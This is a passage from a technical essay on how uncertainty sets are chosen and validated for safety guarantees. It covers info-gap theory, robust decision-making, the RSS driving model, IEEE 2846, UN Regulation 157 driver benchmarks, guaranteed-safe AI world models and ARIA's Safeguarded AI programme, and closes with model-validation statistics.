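Ben-Haim replies that info-gap isn't a local analysis because its sets expand, usually without limit. This doesn't answer the objection, because plan C fails at 1.0 and nothing that happens in larger sets can change the plan's horizon.

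Ben-Haim gives a better reply in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012). He says that confidence is warranted only near the models if the horizon is small, but over a wide domain if it is large. A plan with a horizon of 3.9 in a range of 4 would be safe almost everywhere, however bad the estimate. But this doesn't help to choose between plans A and C, because neither has a horizon close to 4.

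Ben-Haim says that the analyst must judge whether a horizon is large. That judgment requires some idea of how wrong the estimate could be. A mechanic might reasonably say that a shortfall of 1 is ordinary and a shortfall of 3 is almost unheard of, but then the uncertainty is no longer severe in the sense of the first premise. Sniedovich argues that if the estimate is good enough for the method to work, the uncertainty isn't severe.

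Ben-Haim also points out that a global worst-case analysis, which covers everything the laws of science allow, may be too conservative to be useful. When people understand a process poorly, they may be unable to separate extreme but possible cases from impossible ones. For the robot, the global worst case is total brake failure, which rules out every plan without a backup. Sniedovich acknowledges this problem and says that a worst-case analysis should include the adverse conditions that matter and leave out overly pessimistic ones.

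Whether locality defeats the method therefore depends on how the designer uses it. She can soundly use the horizon to find how much error a plan can withstand and compare that with separate evidence about the error. Without such evidence, the horizon is a poor way to choose between plans, and this is the situation that Ben-Haim's theory was supposed to address.

### The evidence from ecology

Ecologists were among the main users of info-gap theory. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, discusses efforts to save the Sumatran rhino. In 1987, Maguire, Seal and Brussard compared moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. In a simplified version of the figures, captive breeding had an expected utility of about 0.16, against 0.09 for each of the others. Policy makers adopted captive breeding, with what Sprenger calls "disastrous consequences".

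In 2005, Regan and colleagues, including Ben-Haim, reanalysed the problem. They found that captive breeding was the best option only if the errors in the estimated probabilities and utilities were small, and that a new reserve was more robust to larger errors. Sprenger considers this an improvement on simply maximizing expected utility, but says that info-gap would be clearly inadequate if the initial estimate were grossly mistaken. The case is also weak evidence for the method, because the reanalysis came after the failure and nobody knows how a new reserve would have turned out.

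*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the theory's ecological applications. It listed four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary choices in modelling the errors, and appeals to plausibility that the theory doesn't justify. The reviewers also found that ecologists almost always applied info-gap to uncertain parameters, ignoring errors in the model's structure and dependence between parameters, which can be just as severe. They thought the theory had strengths as well as weaknesses, but advised ecologists not to use it as a default.

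Their concern about plausibility applies directly to Ben-Haim's reply about large horizons. Sniedovich's *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) quotes a passage in which Hayes and colleagues call appeals to plausibility incompatible with the theory's core premise.

The statistician David Fox, who had published an info-gap paper with Ben-Haim and Hayes in 2007, took a milder view in a 2014 note reprinted by the Info-Gap Center. Fox saw nothing fundamentally wrong with the theory but thought it was little more than a formal sensitivity analysis. He said the theory lacked case studies in which it had led to better decisions than established methods.

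### Satisficing as a standard for rational choice

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice when maximizing expected utility may be self-deceptive. They recommend the option that gives a good enough outcome "under the widest set of circumstances".

Ben-Haim gives an argument for satisficing. Suppose the robot's present brakes are certain to stop it in 0.9 m, while new brakes are expected to stop it in 0.6 m but might do much worse. The present brakes are certain to stop the robot in time if the shelf is 1 m away. If it is 0.8 m away, they are certain to fail, so the new ones can't be worse. Either way, the designer doesn't need to know any probabilities to pick the brakes that are at least as likely to succeed.

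This is a good argument for starting from the requirement, but it doesn't justify ranking plans by their horizons. Plan C literally succeeds under the widest set of circumstances, while plan A succeeds over the widest interval that starts at the estimate, so someone can accept satisficing and still choose plan C.

Choosing plan C because it is safe on 97.5% of the range may bring back the probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise this worry about measures of robustness in *Tough enough?*, though they suggest that it may be answerable. They cite Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972), who measured robustness by counting the acceptable long-run outcomes that remain possible after a decision, and who noted that using this measure is equivalent to treating all the outcomes as equally likely.

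The percentages for the robot also depend on the scale used to describe conditions. If the designer uses the distance that the ordinary brakes need, the range runs from 0.5 m to infinity and plan A is safe only up to 1 m, which is no longer half of the range. Counting safe conditions therefore requires a judgement about which conditions matter, just as measuring distance from an estimate does.

### Searching a wide range of scenarios

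Robust decision-making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, an American research organisation, starts from a plausible range for each uncertain input rather than a single estimate. As Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, analysts build a computer model and choose some candidate policies. They run every policy in a large number of possible futures and look for the factors that make each one fail. Finally, they search the full range for counterexamples to their conclusions. If they find any, they can revise the policies and repeat the analysis.

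In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used this method to ask whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. They used a search algorithm to select 1,611 combinations of inputs that represented the full range. They then varied the five inputs that mattered most and measured each policy's *regret*, which is how far it fell short of the best policy for the same inputs. They found that taxes with subsidies could be more effective than taxes alone if consumers' preferences differed and either the technology offered significant increasing returns to scale or people could learn about it by adopting it.

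For the robot, testing shortfalls from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.05 gives 81 cases. Plan A fails in 40 of them and plan C in two, a difference that the horizon doesn't show. But with steps of 0.25, none of the 17 cases falls in the band of shortfalls where plan C fails, so the plan appears never to fail. The final search for counterexamples might find the band, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The horizon calculation covers every shortfall up to the first failure, so it can't miss the band.

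RDM also depends on an assumed set, because someone has to choose the plausible ranges. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Lempert and colleagues as saying that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but shows decision-makers the main trade-offs. This aim is more modest than ranking the plans, and it suits a choice like the one between plans A and C, where the designer needs to know that plan A fails on very slippery floors and plan C fails only in one narrow band.

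### Balls around data and pictures

The locality objection also applies to the Wasserstein and φ-divergence balls used in DRO and to certificates for image classifiers, because each covers a neighbourhood of one central point. The largest certified radius around an image is a lower bound on its radius of stability, which is the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently.

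However, the premise that the centre is a poor guess often doesn't hold for classifier certificates or DRO. A classifier's certificate is centred on the actual input, and if an attacker can change that image only slightly, the altered version must be close to the original. In DRO, the centre is usually recorded data, and sampling theory can limit the distance between that data and the distribution that produced it, as it did for the robot's log. Info-gap theory has no comparable evidence about how far its estimate is from the truth.

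The objection applies again when conditions change by an unknown amount, for example when somebody polishes the warehouse floor or the lighting in a picture changes. The certificates still hold for the sets they cover, but they are not evidence that the system is robust to these changes.

Rankings are more open to this criticism than individual certificates. Suppose one classifier has an average certified radius of 0.5 and another has 0.3. The first is better against an attacker who can change a picture by 0.4. But it might misread every speed sign at dusk while the second reads them correctly, just as plan A fails on slippery floors that plan C can handle.

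## Assumptions settled by judgement

Measurements can show how often a condition occurs, but someone still has to decide how rare it must be before a proof may ignore it. Safety engineers often include any condition that is *reasonably foreseeable*. For automated driving, IEEE (2022), an engineering association that publishes technical standards, defines this as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

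The definition excludes the impossible but sets no minimum for a credible rate. IEEE's review of published measurements lists a top speed of 1.8 m/s for people walking and 12.4 m/s for people running across a junction, which is about as fast as the best sprinters. Someone standing 3 m from a car's path would reach it in 1.7 seconds at the walking speed and 0.24 seconds at the running speed. A car that allowed for the running speed from everyone on the pavement would have to drive very slowly through town, but one that allowed only for the walking speed could hit a child running after a ball.

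### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, proposed a way to write such limits into a proof. They point out that no car can rule out every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. Test driving can't establish that a car is safe enough either, because showing that it causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

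The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model (RSS) is meant to provide a narrower guarantee, that the car never causes an accident. It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind.

A following distance is safe under RSS if the follower avoids a collision in this worst case: the leader suddenly brakes at its assumed maximum, B. The follower accelerates at a for its response time ρ, then brakes at only b until it stops. If the follower starts at speed v and the leader at speed u, the smallest safe distance is

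vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the follower covers, and the last is the distance the leader covers. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the follower brakes less hard than the leader. Once their speeds are equal, the leader is the slower car from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The follower takes 1 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 30 + 1 + 128 = 159 m before stopping. A leader that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 75 m, so the safe distance is 84 m. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 45 m and the safe distance rises to 114 m.

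| Assumed maximum braking by the leader (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84 | 1,210 |
| 8 | 103 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 114 | 910 |
| No limit | 159 | 660 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the safe distance. Raising the assumed value from 6 to 10 m/s² reduces the road's capacity by a quarter, and that loss falls mostly on people who did not design the car.

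If the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the follower to respond at least as well as the formula assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the follower then never hits the leader, as long as the leader brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses the rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that the rule prevents collisions.

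Suppose the designer assumes the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s², but it brakes at 10. A follower 84 m behind that does no better than the formula assumes will hit the stopped car at 15.5 m/s (about 56 km/h). A follower that holds its speed during the response time and then brakes at 5 m/s² will stop 9 m short of it. Cautious assumptions about the follower can therefore hide a mistaken assumption about the leader, so a record without collisions is weak evidence that 6 m/s² was the right value.

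Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a following car can't know how hard the car ahead can brake. If it assumed no limit on that braking, it would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

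Better brakes can reduce the extra following distance this caution requires. A follower that always brakes at 6 m/s² or more needs a gap of only 71 m, even if the leader might brake at 10 m/s². The car behind the follower then has to allow for that harder braking.

### What the IEEE standards leave open

IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, specifies which assumptions developers have to consider but not which values to use. It describes common scenarios, such as driving behind another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view, and gives a minimum set of assumptions about other road users for each. These assumptions limit how hard a vehicle ahead brakes, and the sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time of a road user alongside.

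The final draft that the working group presented in January 2022 gave these limits as symbols without numerical values, and the standard set no pass mark for any scenario. Two developers can therefore both say they have considered the leader's braking, even if one assumes 6 m/s² and the other 10 m/s².

According to IEEE's working group, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car could correctly calculate that it must stay 114 m from another vehicle, but its camera could get that vehicle's position wrong by 40 m. The 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a, still calls for a minimum set of assumptions and has the same exclusions.

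IEEE 3321-2024, which IEEE (2025) describes as a recommended practice, supplements the standard with guidance on the missing numbers. It covers how to choose values for a given scenario, update them as the situation changes, and check them against the developer's performance targets, but the developer still picks the values.

Regulators had fixed very few of these numbers by 2022. The working group cited a German rule under which an automated vehicle may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². That is close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, so setting the figure takes little judgement about how people drive. In the example above, the rule adds 30 m to the gap between cars.

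Recorded traffic is another source of values. Researchers have applied the IEEE 2846 method to UniD, a dataset of recorded road users. They defined the scenarios, chose the aspects of motion that matter for safety, and used software to extract bounds on them from the recordings. This gives a developer numbers to use, but they describe the places and people in the recordings.

Suppose the bound is the hardest braking in 999 recorded events. If the next event is exchangeable with those, it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the bound. A car that meets ten such events a day could then meet one that exceeds the bound about every hundred days. The recordings support that estimate, but they can't show whether that rate is acceptable.

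### A "competent and careful" driver

UN Regulation 157 judges automated lane-keeping systems against a "competent and careful" human driver rather than a list of limits. The system has to do at least as well as that driver. The regulation describes two computer models of such a driver, which can help decide whether a crash was preventable. The system may be excused for a crash that the modelled driver could not have avoided.

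*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers in 38 near-crashes on American roads. In each, a slower car abruptly changed lanes in front of the driver. The researchers removed the driver's reaction from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed and used each model to determine when braking began. Without braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

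| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| When it brakes | 1.15 s after the other car strays from the middle of its lane, if a collision is less than 2 s away | When the predicted paths suggest a risk of collision |
| Timing compared with the human driver | Later in 27 of the 34 events where it braked, with a median delay of 0.5 s | Earlier in 28 of 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 s |
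| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. Unlike people, the threshold model waits the same 1.15 seconds however fast the other car is coming. The fuzzy model can brake too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

The human drivers had no crashes because only drivers who avoided crashing were included in the sample. This had a limited effect, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The sample also left out events in which distraction played a part, which favours the humans. However, 66% of the drivers were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed American drivers, and people who noticed the danger early and slowed gently were unlikely to enter the database. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were about average or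 somewhat less safe, so a competent and careful model should have braked earlier than they did. Thirty-eight events are too few to measure how often either model goes wrong, but they are enough to cast serious doubt on the threshold model.

The regulation's "competent and careful" driver standard is a judgement about how much safety the public can demand, but whether a particular model brakes like such a driver is a question of fact. The regulators seem to have got that fact wrong in both directions, because the threshold model could excuse an automated car for a crash that ordinary people avoid, while the fuzzy model could fail a car for a crash that no person could have avoided. If regulators want automated cars to be better than people, they should adopt that standard openly instead of getting it from a modelling error.

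### World models for general AI systems

The following-distance rule needs assumptions about a few numbers. A general AI system might write software, advise patients or run a supply chain, and its designers would need assumptions about everything those actions could affect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making these assumptions explicit in a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

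They ask that the world model cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. Formally, the model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A credal set is an ambiguity set that can change with the situation. When the warehouse robot passes a doorway, for example, the set might contain every distribution in which a worker steps out with a probability between 1% and 5%.

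When nobody can defend even a range of probabilities, the designer can list the things the worker might do and have the verifier check each one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour because they doubt that a model of it can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. The designer doesn't have to predict what the worker will do, but she does have to limit the list. If it includes everything physically possible, such as leaping in front of a robot that can't stop in time, the robot can't safely move. The same problem arose with the leader whose braking was unlimited.

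The proposal grades world models by how much safety they would give if they worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics is at level 4. A single system can mix levels, for example with a higher-level model of its sensors and a lower-level model of the people around it.

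### Whether anyone can validate such a model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, and that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool showed that bugs in the program wouldn't make it fail, but not that the rover would land safely. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions.

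Biology is much harder. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Society may be even harder, because to prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, a modeller would need to know who will read it and where they might repost it.

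A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That requires a list of pathogens and a reliable check on the machine, not a simulated human body. This is a good reply for the synthesiser, although the guarantee wouldn't cover a pathogen missing from the list. But Dickson's objection does apply to a more ambitious system that Dalrymple and colleagues also describe, which would verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set bound.

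Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include its own unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in a million. Someone has to justify that number, and past data may not help, because Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

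They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This is the weakest of the three arguments. A dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. A system could also make excellent predictions in a form that no person can audit.

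Their remaining answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that these are at least written down in a world model. This is correct, and it is a good reason not to prefer testing for supposedly assuming less. But it doesn't make any particular model valid. Dickson's objection is strong against a claim that an AI system will not harm society, but fairly weak against a claim that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

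### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

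*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) explains that the programme has since stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI models, because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went into tools for modelling and verification.

David Dalrymple has since moved from director to technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now runs the programme. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, but existing projects of that kind will run to their scheduled end.

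As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. They will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used hardware and software, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they aren't a concession to Dickson. But they move the near-term work towards systems that people can describe far more exactly than they can describe society. Even for these systems, somebody has to assume what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

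The assumptions matter more when proofs are easier to produce. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore also funding ways for people to audit those assumptions, and research on how the people affected could deliberate over which risks are acceptable.

### Who should choose the edge

There is a good case for letting engineers set the boundary of the uncertainty set. Writing into law the assumption that cars brake at no more than 6 m/s² doesn't stop them from braking harder. Engineers know how hard tyres and brakes can stop a car, and they can measure how often drivers brake at that limit. Regulation 157 shows the problem with putting an official benchmark into force without enough of this checking. Sometimes a system can assume the physical limit and still perform acceptably,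 as when the following car has very good brakes, and then there is hardly anything left to decide.

The case for a political choice starts with who it affects. A smaller assumed set puts more risk on the people in the car ahead, and a larger one takes road space from everyone. The choice also affects who is to blame. Under RSS, a follower that kept its distance and responded properly isn't responsible for a collision. If the law set the assumed braking limit at 6 m/s², a driver who braked at 10 m/s² to avoid a child and was hit from behind couldn't blame the automated car under that rule. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a society accepts.

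Deciding how much risk to accept and finding the braking assumption that meets it are separate steps. Suppose a public body decides to accept one death per billion hours of driving from lead vehicles that brake harder than assumed, and that one in 100 such events kills someone. Lead vehicles may then exceed the assumed braking level once in 10 million hours. The public body has to set the acceptable death rate by judgement, because no engineering result can supply it. Engineers then have to find the braking level that lead vehicles exceed that rarely, and public debate can't help them do so. If they have only 100,000 hours of recordings, they can't observe an event that rare, and the cautious course is to assume that lead vehicles may brake as hard as is physically possible.

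Manufacturers should not make the first choice alone, because they gain from a smaller set and other people carry much of the risk. They hold much of the data, so they should have to publish how often recorded conditions exceed the limits they assume. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in other safety-critical industries, where developers state every assumption behind their safety case and regulators can challenge it.

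Max Tegmark, one of their co-authors, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI* and says that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are. Such a law would have to regulate the assumed set as well as the bound. Otherwise a developer could meet any bound by assuming people always behave well.

For general AI systems, the engineering step is missing. Even if the public agreed on an acceptable risk, nobody would know how to turn it into a set of ways that people and institutions might respond to a new system. Until someone does, a regulator should accept certificates for narrow properties, such as who can log in to a machine, and decide about the wider risks on other evidence.

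## Checking the set against data

A single stop with a braking shortfall of 1.2 m/s² refutes the assumption that the warehouse robot's shortfall never exceeds 1 m/s². No number of stops within that limit can confirm the assumption, because the next one might exceed it. In *Model Validation* (1992), Smith and Doyle call the term in their title misleading because an experiment can only invalidate a model.

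An ambiguity set is harder to refute, because most single outcomes are possible under some distribution in it. If the designer assumes that at most 30% of stops are wet, one wet stop is no evidence against that assumption, but ten in a row would be, because the probability of ten independent stops all being wet would be at most about 1 in 170,000.

### What a clean record shows

Data can be used to put an upper limit on how often the real shortfall leaves the assumed set. If each stop independently has probability p of exceeding the bound, the probability that n stops all stay within it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A designer who sees 300 stops all stay within the bound can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1%. When n is large and all n stops stay within the bound, the 95% limit is about 3/n.

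| Claimed limit on violations | Clean stops needed for 95% confidence | Time at one stop a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A single violation would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion stops. A fleet of 1,000 robots could supply 3 billion in 5.7 years, but only if their stops were independent. Stops by robots on the same floor are not independent, because the same spill can affect several of them.

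Suppose the shortfall exceeds the bound only when there is oil on the floor, and oil stays there all day. Then either every stop in a day is a violation or none is. If the designer made her 300 stops over 30 days, she has 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the share of days with oil is 9.5%. If she made them over three days, the limit is 63%. Using more robots on the same floor would not lower either limit.

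Real dependence is usually weaker than this, so the effective number of trials lies between the number of days and the number of stops. If the record contains no violations, the designer can't tell where in that range the number falls, because there is no evidence of how violations cluster.

More elaborate guarantees also depend on independence. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, start from a known model of a system and a finite sample of disturbances. If their procedure accepts the system, with confidence at least 1 − δ the system stays in its safe region for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The engineer doesn't need to know the distribution of the disturbances. But the proof assumes that each disturbance, in the sample and in use, is drawn independently from that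 distribution, which isn't true when, for example, a gust lasts for many steps.

### Whether the set could have produced the record

The designer often can't observe a disturbance directly and has to infer it from noisy readings. Control engineers handle this with *model invalidation*. Smith and Doyle start with a nominal model and limits on the noise and the model's errors, then check whether any noise and model error within those limits would together reproduce the recorded data exactly. If none would, the data refute the model, without any assumptions about the real machine.

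Suppose the robot brakes from 2 m/s, the shortfall w is constant during each stop and at most 1, and the speed sensor is never wrong by more than 0.05 m/s. After half a second, the true speed is w/2, which is at most 0.5 m/s. A reading of 0.54 m/s is consistent with the set, because w could be 1 and the sensor wrong by 0.04 m/s. A reading of 0.60 m/s refutes the set, because the sensor would have to be wrong by at least 0.10 m/s.

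The designer now knows that one of her assumptions is false, but not which one. If she raises the permitted sensor error to 0.10, the robot can still brake 0.67 m from the shelf. If she keeps the sensor limit and raises the limit on w to 1.1, the robot needs 0.69 m. If she assumes the sensor is perfect, w must have been 1.2, and the robot needs 0.71 m.

Smith and Doyle call choosing these limits a poorly posed problem, because engineers see only inputs and outputs and can blame the whole misfit on either noise or the model. They say that in practice engineers run many experiments to separate the two. The robot's designer could test the sensor by itself while the robot rolls at a known speed with its brakes off.

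The computation finds the smallest noise and model error that would explain a record, on a scale where each limit equals 1. A result above 1 refutes the model. Smith and Doyle's 1992 version needs frequency-domain measurements, and they admit that their assumptions are very restrictive for anyone planning an experiment. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, work directly with readings taken over time. Their test reduces to a convex feasibility problem or a linear program, which standard software can solve.

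### Fitting a set to measured behaviour

Engineers can also search for the smallest uncertainty set consistent with the recorded data. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, aim for *reachset conformance*, which means that at every time step and in every test case, the model's reachable outputs contain every output the real system can produce. A proof that the model avoids collisions then also holds for the real system. They note that with finitely many measurements, engineers can check conformance for those measurements but can't prove it in general.

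To fit the set, the designer supplies a nominal model and the shape of each uncertainty set. The computer then calculates the scaling factors that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement. When the model's equations are known, this calculation is a linear program.

Suppose the robot's speed readings exceed the prediction for perfect brakes by up to 0.30 m/s after a quarter of a second and up to 0.55 m/s after half a second. Some readings also fall below the prediction, by up to 0.05 m/s. If a is the limit on the shortfall and b the limit on sensor error, the program requires

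0.25a + b ≥ 0.30, 0.5a + b ≥ 0.55 and b ≥ 0.05.

The set that the designer assumed before, a = 1 and b = 0.05, gives the narrowest ranges of predicted readings. Without the low readings, the third condition disappears and the answer becomes a = 1.2 and b = 0. Both answers fit the high readings, and the program selects the one with the smaller total width of ranges. How the designer measures width therefore affects how much of the misfit she attributes to weak brakes.

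Sometimes no scaling factors can make a model consistent with the data. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) describes a pendulum model whose uncertainty sets allow no error in how its angle changes. If the measured angle changes differently than the measured velocity implies, no scaling factors can make the model reproduce the measured states, and the designer has to change the shape of the sets.

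Reachset conformance checks each time step separately, so it can accept a sequence of readings that the model cannot produce. With a = 1 and b = 0.05, the robot's model allows readings from 0.95 to 1.30 m/s after a quarter of a second and up to 0.55 m/s after half a second. Readings of 1.00 and then 0.54 m/s are both within these limits. But the first implies that w is at most 0.2 and the second that it is at least 0.98, so no constant shortfall explains both. *Trace conformance* requires the model to reproduce the whole sequence. The designer would need it if her controller eased off the brakes after a good early reading.

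Lützow and colleagues fit sets for both properties and for a stricter one, simulation conformance, which also requires the model to reproduce the system's measured internal state. In simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor, the sets for trace-conformant models were nearly the same size as those for reachset-conformant models. The trace-conformant models reproduced at least 97% of unseen runs on average, while the reachset-conformant models reproduced none. Fitting was also faster for trace conformance, so there was little reason to choose the weaker property, reachset conformance, in these cases.

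For nonlinear systems, the program uses a linear approximation of the model, and Lützow and colleagues then enlarge the sets to cover the approximation's error. This matters most for simulation conformance. Without the enlargement, the share of runs the model could reproduce fell from about 90% to 70% as disturbances to the quadrotor grew sixteenfold. Enlarging the sets by up to 30% let the model reproduce every run used for fitting and about 96% of unseen ones.

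### What a fitted set guarantees about the next run

A fitted set contains all the runs used to fit it, so they are weaker evidence than 300 clean stops under a bound chosen beforehand. Lützow and colleagues allow for this by counting the scaling factors. With d factors, at most d of the n runs determine the fitted sizes, and removing any of the others would change nothing. If the runs are independent and the next run comes from the same distribution, then the chance that the set fails to explain the next run is at most ε, with confidence at least

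1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from n. For d = 1, this is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the formula for a clean record. With 300 runs and one factor, the 95% limit on failures is again 1%. With five factors it is about 3%, and bringing it down to 1% takes more than 900 runs. A designer who describes the uncertainty in more detail therefore needs more data to support the same claim.

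To test the formula, the researchers fitted 2,400 pendulum models, each to between 50 and 200 runs. Only five models covered fewer unseen runs than the limit for 99% confidence, a level that allows for 24 such failures. The researchers also compared their method with one that fits the set on some runs and uses the rest to set its size by conformal calibration. In 50 repetitions with 200 quadrotor runs, the new method always covered at least 90% of unseen runs, while the other method fell short in up to 12 of the repetitions.

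Lützow and colleagues fitted a trace-conformant model to 200 measured runs of a KUKA industrial robot arm, and the model reproduced 98% of unseen runs. They smoothed the signals, then took every run, for both fitting and testing, from random moments in recordings of the same 34 trajectories. The 98% is good evidence about other moments in those recordings, but it doesn't show how the model would do with a new task or a sudden shock. The researchers state that the guarantee does not hold under changed operating conditions.

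### Models that the data could not have ruled out

Economists have also sized sets by checking whether the available data could have distinguished each alternative from the nominal model. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, studied economies in which people know that their models are approximations and choose rules robust to a permitted statistical discrepancy. In later work they set the size of that discrepancy with a *detection-error probability*. Suppose a statistician sees a sample the same size as the real data and picks whichever of two models makes it more likely. The detection-error probability is the average of her error rates on samples from the nominal model and samples from the alternative. It is 50% for indistinguishable models and close to zero for very different ones. The assumed set includes the alternatives whose detection-error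 probability is above a chosen level, such as 10%.

Suppose the robot's model predicts the shortfall with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², and the designer has data from 100 stops. If the errors are normally distributed, an alternative with an average error of 0.077 m/s² has a detection-error probability of 10%. With a 10% cutoff, the set includes every average error up to 0.077 m/s², or about 2.6 standard errors. This is more cautious than an ordinary 95% upper limit, which allows 1.6 standard errors. With 10,000 stops, the largest average error in the set falls to 0.0077 m/s². The 10% cutoff is a matter of judgement, and choosing 5% would raise the largest average error for 100 stops to 0.099 m/s².

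This method can leave out the most harmful alternatives because they are easy to detect. Suppose somebody polishes the floor and the average error jumps to 1.0. One stop on the polished floor would be enough to identify the right model more than 95% of the time, so the detection-error rule excludes this alternative. But the designer's log contains no stops on the polished floor. If she allows for errors of up to 0.3, as in the conformal example, about 99% of stops there will exceed her allowance, and she will probably detect the change when the robot hits the shelf on its first stop.

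The rule is better suited to errors that were present all along. Suppose the brakes fail completely once in 500 stops. A log of 100 stops has an 82% chance of containing no failure, so the detection-error probability is 41%. This alternative therefore easily stays in the set, if the designer considered it.

Hansen and Sargent also describe economies in which even an infinite sample can't show that a model is wrong. The robot's designer faces a similar problem if the robot never exceeds 2 m/s, because its log will contain no stops from 3 m/s however long it becomes.

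### Checking the set during operation

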